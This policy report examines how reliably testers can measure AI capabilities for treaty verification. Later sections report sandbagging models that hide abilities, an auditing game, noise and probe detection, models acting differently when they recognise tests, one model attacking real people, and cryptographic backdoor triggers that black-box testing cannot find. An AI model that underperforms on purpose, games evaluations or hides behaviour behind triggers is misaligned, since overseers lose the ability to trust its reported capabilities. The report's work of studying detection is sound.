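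Comparing two models is easier than measuring one. If both attempt the same tasks, a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores, and much of that error cancels in the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing the results can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. This would help two states that care about the gap between their models, provided both let a tester set the same tasks.

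### Three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. They were members of a new network of government institutes, and International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results:

| Institute | GSM8K (school maths) | SQuAD 2.0 (reading) |
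|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All three institutes put eight worked examples in front of each maths problem, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Their first results still differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and the limit it set on the text's length. Singapore then revised its score.

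The reading scores differed because the American team put more effort into getting a high score. It asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. The margins in the table appear to be single standard errors. Doubling them to get approximate 95% intervals still leaves an eight-point gap between the British range and the American one. With a treaty limit of 80, the American institute would have reported a breach and the other two would have reported compliance, even though all three tested the same model weights and had narrow intervals.

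These were friendly institutes that met every week and had access to the weights. Rivals would have to exchange the same code and logs to settle such a dispute, and the logs contain the test questions. The network, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), ran two more joint exercises in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published exercise after those and noted that the United States took no part in the third. China is not a member, so the exercises give no direct evidence of how far the American and Chinese institutes would disagree.

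### Tools, faults and graders

Differences grow when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. The program that runs these steps and supplies the tools is called a scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports results on a test of software repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% with a bare command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano went from 37.4% to 52.1%, overtaking mini. With OpenAI's scaffold, nano also scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 did with a bare command line (50.5%).

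Smaller changes may matter much less. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that in the third joint exercise, neither rewording the instructions nor removing one tool had a statistically significant effect on the hacking scores. A model that lost its Python tool could still start Python from the command line. The institutes tested only two models and a few variations, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

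Faults in the test environment can also distort a score. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two models ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks that they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults probably lowered the scores. Anthropic found a less obvious case on a statistics task. Some models began by installing a large set of standard packages, and on a machine with little memory they crashed before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and were unaffected, so the amount of memory partly decided which model looked better.

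Graders add their own error. Many tests use a second AI model to mark answers that no simple program can check. UK AISI reports that in the third exercise, two such judges disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time on whether an agent had behaved safely. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ignoring the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions made standard errors 53–70% too small. As more data was collected, the nominal 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true one less often.

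### Token budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task, to control costs and keep results comparable. A model that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was about to succeed.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the caps on seven benchmarks. For five of them, they calculated the average gain over the largest budget that published tests typically use:

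| Benchmark | Typical budget | Raised budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
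| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gain also depends partly on whether the tester tells the model after each answer if it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain averaged 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for cyberattacks, because a hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked. Someone who asks a model an open scientific question has no such feedback, so a test that provides it could overstate how useful the model would be.

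The token budget has a large effect on hacking scores. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the time horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed the institute's 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. By contrast, doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens in the third joint exercise produced almost no extra successes. The models in that exercise were weaker, and one tended to use up its tokens on unproductive attempts.

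Newer models make better use of large token budgets, so a fixed cap misses more of their capability as models improve. It also makes the gap between a leading model and an older one look smaller than it would be with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets.

For a government, knowing when to stop raising the token budget is harder than paying for the tests. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 285 tasks would cost around $14,000. But each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so going from 50 to 100 million tokens might add as much as going from 25 to 50 million did.

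### Refusals and retraining

A model with safety training may refuse a hacking task that it could have completed, and an automatic grader will mark the refusal as a failure. If a model scores 46% after refusing a tenth of the tasks, and would have solved those as often as it solved the others, its score should have been 51%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the NAAIMES network's July 2026 guidance, advises testers to read transcripts for refusals and to record whether the developer's safeguards were on. It says there is no robust method for avoiding unintended refusals.

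Retraining the model might reveal more. A tester with the weights can train it on examples of the task, or train it not to refuse, and so get closer to what a determined user could achieve. The institutes in the third exercise changed prompts, tools and settings but not the weights, and NAAIMES's advice on elicitation also concentrates on prompts and settings. Neither the exercise nor the advice estimates how much retraining would improve results.

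### Scores that are too high

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, raises a score. An honest developer can cause it by accident when collecting training data from websites where public questions have spread. A model that would otherwise score 40%, but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the tasks, will score 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%. With 285 tasks the interval is still ±6 points. Hidden questions reduce the risk, and NIST began a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

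Models can also pass a test without the skill it is supposed to measure. NAAIMES lists agents that look up the answers online or remove the checks that their code fails. Weak checks are a problem even when the model takes no shortcut. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of well-known software projects review AI-written repairs. They found that many repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated checks were not good enough to merge into the software.

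Testers can also inflate a score by trying many prompts. If a tester tries fifty and reports the best score on the same questions, that score partly reflects luck. NAAIMES recommends using 70–80% of the questions to tune the prompts and settings, and the other 20–30% for the final score. This increases sampling error because the final test has fewer questions. With 285 tasks, 57 to 86 remain for the final test, and the margin of error on a score of 46% grows from ±6 points to between ±11 and ±13. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of questions could tune on a smaller share.

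### Language and exhausted tests

In the 2024 exercise, the American institute gave Llama 3.1 the same general-knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute supplied worked examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. A tester working in English could similarly underrate a system built mainly for Chinese. Translating an agent's test takes care, because each tool's name has to match in the instructions, the tool itself and every other tool that calls it.

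A test stops being informative about strong models once they solve nearly all of it. If a model solves all 20 of the hardest tasks, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate on such tasks is above 86%, but learns nothing about harder ones. In the item response formula that CAISI uses, a model that solves everything has no finite ability estimate. UK AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks already has this problem with strong models. Its longest task would take a person 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest ones, so UK AISI could put only a very loose upper limit on the two models' time horizons.

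Those results came from runs capped at 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports the institute as saying that, without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The institute could either keep a cap it knew was too low or remove it and lose the measurement. Only longer, harder tasks would solve this, but they cost more to write and run, so a tester can afford fewer of them and sampling error grows again.

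### When an unchanged model crosses the line

Better elicitation raises the scores of old models as well as new ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that on 12 February 2026 Epoch upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits for its version of that benchmark, and that key models scored significantly higher when retested. UK AISI describes an illustrative model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Under a treaty limit of 20%, that model would comply when tested with the smaller budget. If testers adopted the larger budget a year after signature, the owner would be in breach without having done anything.

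The parties could freeze the whole procedure, including the scaffold, prompts and token budget, and apply the limit to whatever score comes out. This would protect owners from such surprises and make scores from different years comparable. But the frozen score would increasingly understate what people could do with the model, especially as tokens get cheaper and a criminal group can afford a budget that once only a government would have paid for. Updating the procedure would keep the score relevant, but the parties would then have to decide what to do about systems that were legal under the old one. A company could shut down its own service, but nobody can recall weights that the developer has already published.

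The parties to an agreement could also set the limit well below the level they fear. In UK AISI's example, a party worried about a 30% success rate would have to prohibit any system that scores above 5% on the cheaper test. That margin would prohibit some systems that could not reach 30% on any budget, and the right size for it depends on elicitation techniques that nobody has tried yet.

NAAIMES's guidance leaves much of this unresolved. It covers automated tests of models but excludes the interpretation of results and the special problems of testing agents. Yet the hacking tests that a treaty would probably need are mostly agent tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

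## Models that score below their ability

A tester can do everything right and still get a low score because of the model itself. Suppose the tester asks a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and the model returns code that does not run. There are four possible explanations:

| Explanation | State of the model | How the ability could appear later |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Training did not teach the skill | Further training, perhaps a great deal |
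| Removed | The developer took the skill out | Retraining, which may be quick if traces remain |
| Refused | The model has the skill, but safety training or a filter blocks its use | Someone switches off the safeguard or finds a way round it |
| Hidden | The model has the skill and underperforms anyway | Whatever condition ends the underperformance |

Some refusals are easy to spot because the model writes that it cannot help. But a model can also refuse by making a weak attempt, which looks like an ordinary failure in the transcript. The model's written reasoning can help testers tell the two apart, as Charnock and colleagues note, but a tester who sees only the final answer has to guess.

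Developers can also hide an ability by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous skill may only hide it. Similarly, training that stops a model from refusing openly may leave it underperforming without any indication in its output.

For an agreement, the reason for a low score matters mainly because it affects how soon the ability could become available. A state whose model never learned to hack would have to train it further, which takes time and computing power. If the model only refuses to hack, the state can switch off the safeguard almost at once, and a hidden ability can return just as quickly. Two models that both score 40% could therefore justify very different levels of confidence that they will still score that low next month.

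### What 81% shows about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published figures for a model whose lower score has a known cause. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse of the open weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with the material included solved 90.5%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%.

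A tester who saw only the 81% could conclude that the released model can solve about four in five tasks of this kind. The tester could not tell from the score that 9.5 points were missing, because any of the four explanations would account for the 19% of tasks the model failed.

Comparison with other models wouldn't have helped much. A score of 81% looks like a large improvement over K3's 33.3%. But Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro would have looked slightly weaker than that model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A tester might expect such a strong coding model to do better at hacking, but could not have worked out how much better.

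The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If all the tasks were equally hard, the model would have lost about 140 points on CAISI's scale. On the same assumption, the released model would still score about 370 points above K3, so Moonshot slowed the skill's growth without coming close to reversing it.

The case also partly fits two of the explanations. Because Moonshot removed training material, the released model never learned some of what the other build had learned. But it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data. Anyone with the weights could try to supply what was missing, and the 81% does not measure how much work that would take.

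If an agreement had capped scores on this test at 85%, the released model, at 81%, would have complied, while the other build, at 90.5%, would have broken the limit. A tester who downloaded the published weights would have found no violation. Outsiders know about the other build only because Moonshot mentioned it, and the only evidence for it still comes from the company. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the account of the cuts frank but cautioned that nobody outside the company could check its figures at launch. Since the weights were released in November, outsiders have been able to test the 81% build, but not the 90.5% one.

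K3's weakness at hacking in July may have a different explanation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. If that is true, K3 may have learned little about hacking because those outputs contained little of it. A tester who took K3's low score as a lasting limit would have been wrong within three months.

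### Sandbagging by developers and by models

Either the developer or the model itself can cause sandbagging. Researchers have made models underperform on chosen subjects while performing normally on others. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models did badly on tests of dangerous skills but kept their general performance. A developer could therefore mislead an outside tester, though these results are not evidence that any developer has done so.

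The evidence that models sandbag on their own comes mostly from artificial situations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strategically underperformed on capability tests. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B that it classed as sandbagging. The researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from a normal run and checked whether the right answer came back. They concluded that explicit reasoning about the evaluation led the models to choose wrong answers. Because the researchers had set up the situations to provoke sandbagging, the result shows that models can do it but doesn't measure how often they do.

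An inspected government's position would depend on whether the model or its developer caused the sandbagging. If a model sandbags by itself, its owner may declare a false capability in good faith and will probably want help finding the error. If the developer arranged the underperformance, the tester is asking for access from the party that is hiding the capability. Arranged underperformance may also leave less evidence, because a model trained to fail can do so without reasoning about it, whereas a model that has to work out when and how to fail may write down some of its reasoning.

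### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest to see whether testers can catch a sandbagging model. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, Cedar on many subjects and Oak only on hacking puzzles. A secret key restored the performance of both, proving that the ability was there. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not sandbag, but the team had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Maple, for example, sometimes switched languages while reasoning.

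A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbagging models. They had all the weights and a weaker reference model that they knew was honest. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours and could do anything except retrain the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, the sandbagging model Oak. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging and cleared Cedar, the other sandbagging model, as "the only model that should be deployed".

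In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They now correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and cleared Maple, but they dropped their correct suspicion of Oak and still wrongly accused Baobab and Yew, so they were right about two of the five models. One of the three models they accused was sandbagging, a slightly lower proportion than the two in five among all the models.

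These numbers are too small to give a general hit rate. Catching one sandbagging model out of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%. In an easier trial game with five simpler models, the testers caught one of two sandbagging models, had some suspicion of the other, and raised no false alarms. The results of individual methods in the main game are more informative:

| Method | Access needed | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
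|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Answers and written reasoning | Nothing suspicious | Suspicious, but inconclusive | Many false alarms |
| Varying the prompt | Questions and answers | Little improvement | 8 points better at hacking | Often similar improvements |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | The weights | Small, inconsistent improvements | Small, inconsistent improvements | Not a clear contrast: unlocked models improved too |
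| Retraining on one correct answer | Retraining | Full recovery | 35 points better at hacking (found after the game) | Some improvements of 10 points or more |
| Deception probes | Internal states | Clear signal | No useful signal | False alarms on Baobab and Maple |

### Signs in the answers

Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. The testers noticed that Oak kept misusing its tools on the hacking puzzles, but the honest reference model made similar mistakes, so they could not rule out incompetence.

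Transcript reading also produced false alarms. The testers used an AI agent to read the answers of Baobab, a model that was not underperforming on purpose. The agent flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on a science test as suspicious, because a score so close to half might be a deliberate attempt to look average.

A tester can also compare a score with what a model of that size, or with that much training, should achieve. This needs only the scores and a reliable figure for the size, but it can go wrong, as it did with Yew. Yew was a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that just made it look bigger. The testers expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they gave a 95% probability that it was sandbagging, although it performed like the model they had used as their standard of honesty. Taylor and colleagues give no separate hit or false-alarm rate for this comparison.

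Comparing a model's scores on related tasks may not show whether it is hiding an ability. A model that writes excellent software but cannot find simple software flaws may be underperforming deliberately, or it may just have uneven skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, beat Opus 4.6 at contest mathematics but trailed it at hacking. In the auditing game, the small reference model scored 97% at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, well above some much larger honest models. Cedar underperformed on many subjects at once, so no single low score stood out.

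Changing the instructions was no more reliable. The testers tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including some with no obvious connection to the tasks, such as Bible verses. A sandbagging model might be expected to improve sharply when the right prompt stops it from underperforming. Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference model did. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the testers could not establish a normal level of improvement.

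Asking the model directly is easy and needs only black-box access. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to both ordinary models and known sandbaggers. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three of them, including one about underperforming on hacking tasks when it has tools. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on six. In the auditing game, the sandbagging models did not confess more often than the honest ones.

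A more promising idea comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians have to identify patients who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing will score near chance on a multiple-choice test. Someone who scores well below chance must know some of the right answers in order to avoid them. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a guesser will get 25 right on average. A tester who treats a score of 16 or lower as proof of hidden knowledge will wrongly accuse about 2% of guessers.

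*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for below-chance scores in small language models instructed to underperform. The test missed them because they favoured certain answer positions rather than systematically avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation* reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1% of the time. A tester can check for this pattern by shuffling the options, because a model that understands the question should follow the right answer to its new position. The pattern might be visible even when overall accuracy looks normal. But an honest model that can't answer may also favour one letter, and the evidence comes from small models following an instruction. A capable model could answer four-option questions at random, score 25% and pass both checks.

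### Noise in the weights

Adding random noise to a model's weights usually makes it perform worse. If the model performs better, the noise may have disrupted whatever was lowering its performance. To use this method, a tester needs access to the weights or a developer willing to add the noise, but needs the right answers only to mark the test.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) counted a trial as successful if adding noise improved a sandbagging model's score by more than it ever did when the same model was trying normally. Between 61% and 100% of single trials met this standard, depending on the model. The normal runs could not produce false alarms because they set the standard, but a new honest model could still exceed it. The size of the improvement also varied between models and tests, so no fixed threshold would work for all of them.

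Taylor and colleagues got a much weaker result after their game. They divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. A model that scored 40% without noise would therefore reach about 44% if it was sandbagging and about 42% if it was not. The earlier study had found that noise did not improve models unlocked with their password, but in the later study it sometimes did. The method seems to work best on models that are merely following an instruction to do badly. Taylor and colleagues had typically seen the scores of such models double.

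Cost is also a problem, because the tester has to repeat the test at many noise levels, with several random changes at each. This is easy with multiple-choice questions but expensive with hacking tasks that use millions of tokens per attempt.

### Retraining on correct answers

Retraining produced the best results in the auditing game. For each test, the testers repeatedly trained the suspect model on one worked solution from a stronger model. A single example can teach a model very little chemistry, but it may be enough to stop the model from scoring below its ability.

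Cedar recovered completely, improving by roughly as much as it had been underperforming. One science example was enough to raise its hacking score by 17 points. Retraining Oak on other subjects made no difference to its hacking, and the testers took this as a sign of innocence. They had run out of time during the game to set up the training for tasks with tools. When the researchers retrained Oak on one hacking puzzle after the game, its score on such puzzles rose by 35 points. The method therefore has to use examples of the skill that the tester is worried about.

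Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Almost any model could get close to 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to repeat the winning moves. Training the models to stop refusing, which had worked in some earlier studies, raised no scores.

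These false alarms may matter less for a capability cap, because the parties could apply the limit to the score after light retraining, and the tester would not have to prove sandbagging. An honest model that gains 10 points from one example still has a capability that its first score missed, and others could bring it out in the same way. False alarms matter more for a declaration, because an accusation of lying depends on where the improvement came from. Oak's secret key raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while retraining raised it by 35, so even a proven sandbagger's improvement after retraining overstated how much it had been hiding.

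Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from models locked with a secret key than from models that sandbag for reasons of their own. A model could perform well when it detects that it is in training and still underperform elsewhere. Some skills also have no correct answer to train on. A tester can show a model how to solve a hacking puzzle, but may have no example solution for a month of original research.

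Retraining also does little to confirm that a removed ability is gone. The rules of the auditing game barred any honest model whose score had fallen by more than five points during preparation, because the researchers could not reliably verify that a model had lost a skill. If retraining K3.1 Pro on a few attacks raised its score from 81% to 90%, a tester would learn that the skill was easy to restore, but if the score did not change, the tester would learn only that those few examples had not restored it.

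### Probes

A probe is a small statistical classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The testers trained probes on examples of a model playing an honest or a dishonest character, then used them to look for the dishonest pattern during the tests. Outside evaluators need AL3 access to do this on a closed model.

The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, although transcripts and prompts had revealed nothing. The testers did not trust the method enough to act on it, and they had some reason for caution. Baobab's habit of using double negatives set off its probe, and Maple's readings looked high because the testers had compared them with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. Oak's deception readings were no higher when it was underperforming than when it was trying. In effect, the probes flagged one of the two sandbagging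 models and two of the three honest ones.

The game was also an easier test for the probes than an inspection might be, because its rules barred the first team from training its models against them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that later research has found that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception. A probe calibrated on one country's models could therefore give meaningless readings on another's.

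Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that researchers can label, have a similar problem. In the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, the most active feature during the tests had a label about declining an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. A tester who saw this in a foreign model might well conclude that it was deliberately underperforming.

### Models that recognise a test

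Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

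The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility. It may then have decided that the situation was real, or suspected a test and carried on as usual. Anthropic's own investigation used a stricter measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of audit transcripts, readings from inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of the test to a specific choice by the model. The figure for three earlier Anthropic models was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

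Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, meaning ones it concealed, less often when its written reasoning mentioned being tested. They edited that reasoning and counted how often the model then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them.

Reading a model's reasoning will not catch every case of evaluation awareness. Anthropic found internal signs of it in its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, but the model's words expressed it at a rate of only 0.8%. A tester who relied on the written reasoning could have missed most cases.

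This evidence concerns how models choose to behave in safety tests, and it carries over to capability scores only in part. A safety test often tries to pass for a real situation. A capability test usually looks like an exam, and a model has no obvious reason to fail an exam just because it recognises one. Recognition could even raise a score. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that believes this may attempt attacks that it would otherwise refuse. (It also frequently attacked when it said, in answer to a direct question, that real people would be harmed, so the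 belief does not explain everything.)

An international cap would change the incentives, because a high score could lead to restrictions on the model. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment with this incentive. The researchers gave a model a goal that it could pursue only if it stayed in use, then asked it data-analysis questions with and without a note stating that models scoring above a limit would lose some of their capabilities. A lower score with the note would suggest sandbagging.

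A treaty tester could make a similar comparison through an ordinary interface, by asking matching sets of questions with and without signs that the result has consequences. If a model scored 60% on one set of 400 questions and 50% on the other, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% margin on the difference is about ±7 points. But if the model recognised both sets as part of an inspection, it could underperform equally on both, so the comparison would show no difference. The comparison would also fail if the developer had arranged for the model to score low on the subject however the questions were worded.

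Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It wants them to have, at a minimum, the model's raw written reasoning and internal activations, versions with weaker safeguards, and the right to retrain the model. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness by intervening on the model's internals, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do so too. Apollo tests models for the leading developers and would benefit from this access, but the o3 experiment supports its case because it required editing the model's reasoning, which nobody can do from a customer account.

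A tester who has downloaded an open-weight model can already do all of this. For a closed foreign model, the tester would have to ask the inspected party for each item on the list.

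## What no number of questions can rule out

If the inspected party refuses every item on that list, the tester can still ask more questions. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how much this can help when a model behaves differently on a small part of its possible inputs. Finding the behaviour would cost a few hundred thousand dollars with some models, but with others no feasible number of questions would be enough.

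### Rare in testing, common in use

Srivastava uses "triggers" to mean the inputs that bring out the behaviour. Triggers make up at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a larger fraction δ of inputs in actual use. (This δ is not the task difficulty in CAISI's formula.) On all other inputs, the model answers exactly as a safe model would.

Such a gap can arise by accident. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car is tested on data with little snow, so ε is small, but its owner lives where it snows all the time, so δ is close to 1. An inspected party could create the same gap on purpose, with a model that fails at hacking unless the prompt contains a phrase that only the party's staff use.

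Suppose the tester draws questions at random. Each question misses the triggers with probability 1 − ε, so m independent questions all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−mε). Let η be the risk of missing the behaviour that the tester is willing to accept. The tester then needs e^(−mε) to be no larger than η, which gives

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

For ε = 1/10,000 and 95% confidence (η = 0.05), this is 10,000 × ln 20, or about 30,000 questions. The table assumes $10 per question, roughly what one of UK AISI's long hacking attempts cost.

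| What reveals the behaviour | Questions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question in 100 | 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 question in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 question in a million | 3 million | $30 million |
| A password of eight random letters, which the tester guesses at random | 600 billion | $6 trillion |

The formula also shows that if 1,000 random questions reveal nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that ε is below about 0.3%. But this bound applies only to test questions and doesn't limit δ.

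A hidden trigger can be hard to find even when it is much looser than a password. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose hidden behaviour was triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, to see whether it would repeat something from the training that had installed the trigger. Only one text was related to the trigger, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have set off the behaviour.

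### The error that remains

A tester may also want to estimate how a system performs in use. Srivastava measures this by a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible), averaged over the inputs in actual use. L is the gap between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on everything else. Take two models, a safe one and one with triggers. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the loss from m random questions, its expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

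(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the lowest chance that the tester never meets a trigger. In that case, the tester has the same evidence for both models, although their true losses differ by at least δL. It therefore has at best an even chance of putting its estimate on the right side of the midpoint between the two losses, and an estimate on the wrong side is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying this error by the 1/2 chance of making it gives the 1/4 in the bound.

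Suppose δ = L = 1, so that the behaviour appears on every input in use and is as harmful as the scale allows. With ε = 1/10,000 and 1,000 questions, the expected error is at least 0.25 × 0.905, or about 0.23. With 30,000 questions, the bound falls to about 0.01. A tester who has seen 1,000 harmless answers will probably report a loss of 0, which is correct for the safe model. About nine in ten testers of the other model would also see only harmless answers, and a report of 0 would then be wrong by 1, the largest error possible on the scale.

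### Choosing the next question

Testers can follow up an odd answer with similar questions instead of drawing questions at random. This helps if answers to questions near a trigger look different from answers to questions far from one. Srivastava removes such clues by scattering the triggers with a hash function, a rule that assigns an effectively random number to every input. Each new question then has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, whatever the tester has learned so far. With ε = 1/10,000, the chance of hitting a trigger within 1,000 questions is at most 10%.

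The error bound for adaptive testers is (εL/4)(1 − mε), with ε in place of δ. In the example it is only about 0.00002. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so users will rarely meet a behaviour that the tester can hardly find. The theorem shows that adaptive questioning may not find the triggers any faster, but it does not show that the tester will be badly wrong about average performance. Triggers scattered in this way can be rare in the test but common in use only if somebody knows where they are.

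### Behaviour behind a secret key

Cryptography can keep that knowledge private. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute, but only someone with a secret can reverse it in a reasonable time. Srivastava proves that, if such functions exist, some models show the behaviour on every input in use (δ = 1), yet no efficient tester without the secret can tell them from safe models noticeably better than by guessing. With inputs built from 128-bit strings, a random question would hit a trigger about three times in 10³⁹. The proof assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. A tester who could compute the function could make their own triggers.

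Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proved a broader result about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a key change the model's output. They showed that every training procedure has a backdoored version whose models no efficient tester can distinguish from honestly trained ones by asking questions. "Efficient" excludes unlimited computing power but includes anything a government could realistically do. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that these "one-way functions" exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.

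Seeing examples of working triggers does not help anyone make new ones, but a defector who smuggled out one working prompt could still expose a breach, because the tester would only have to repeat it.

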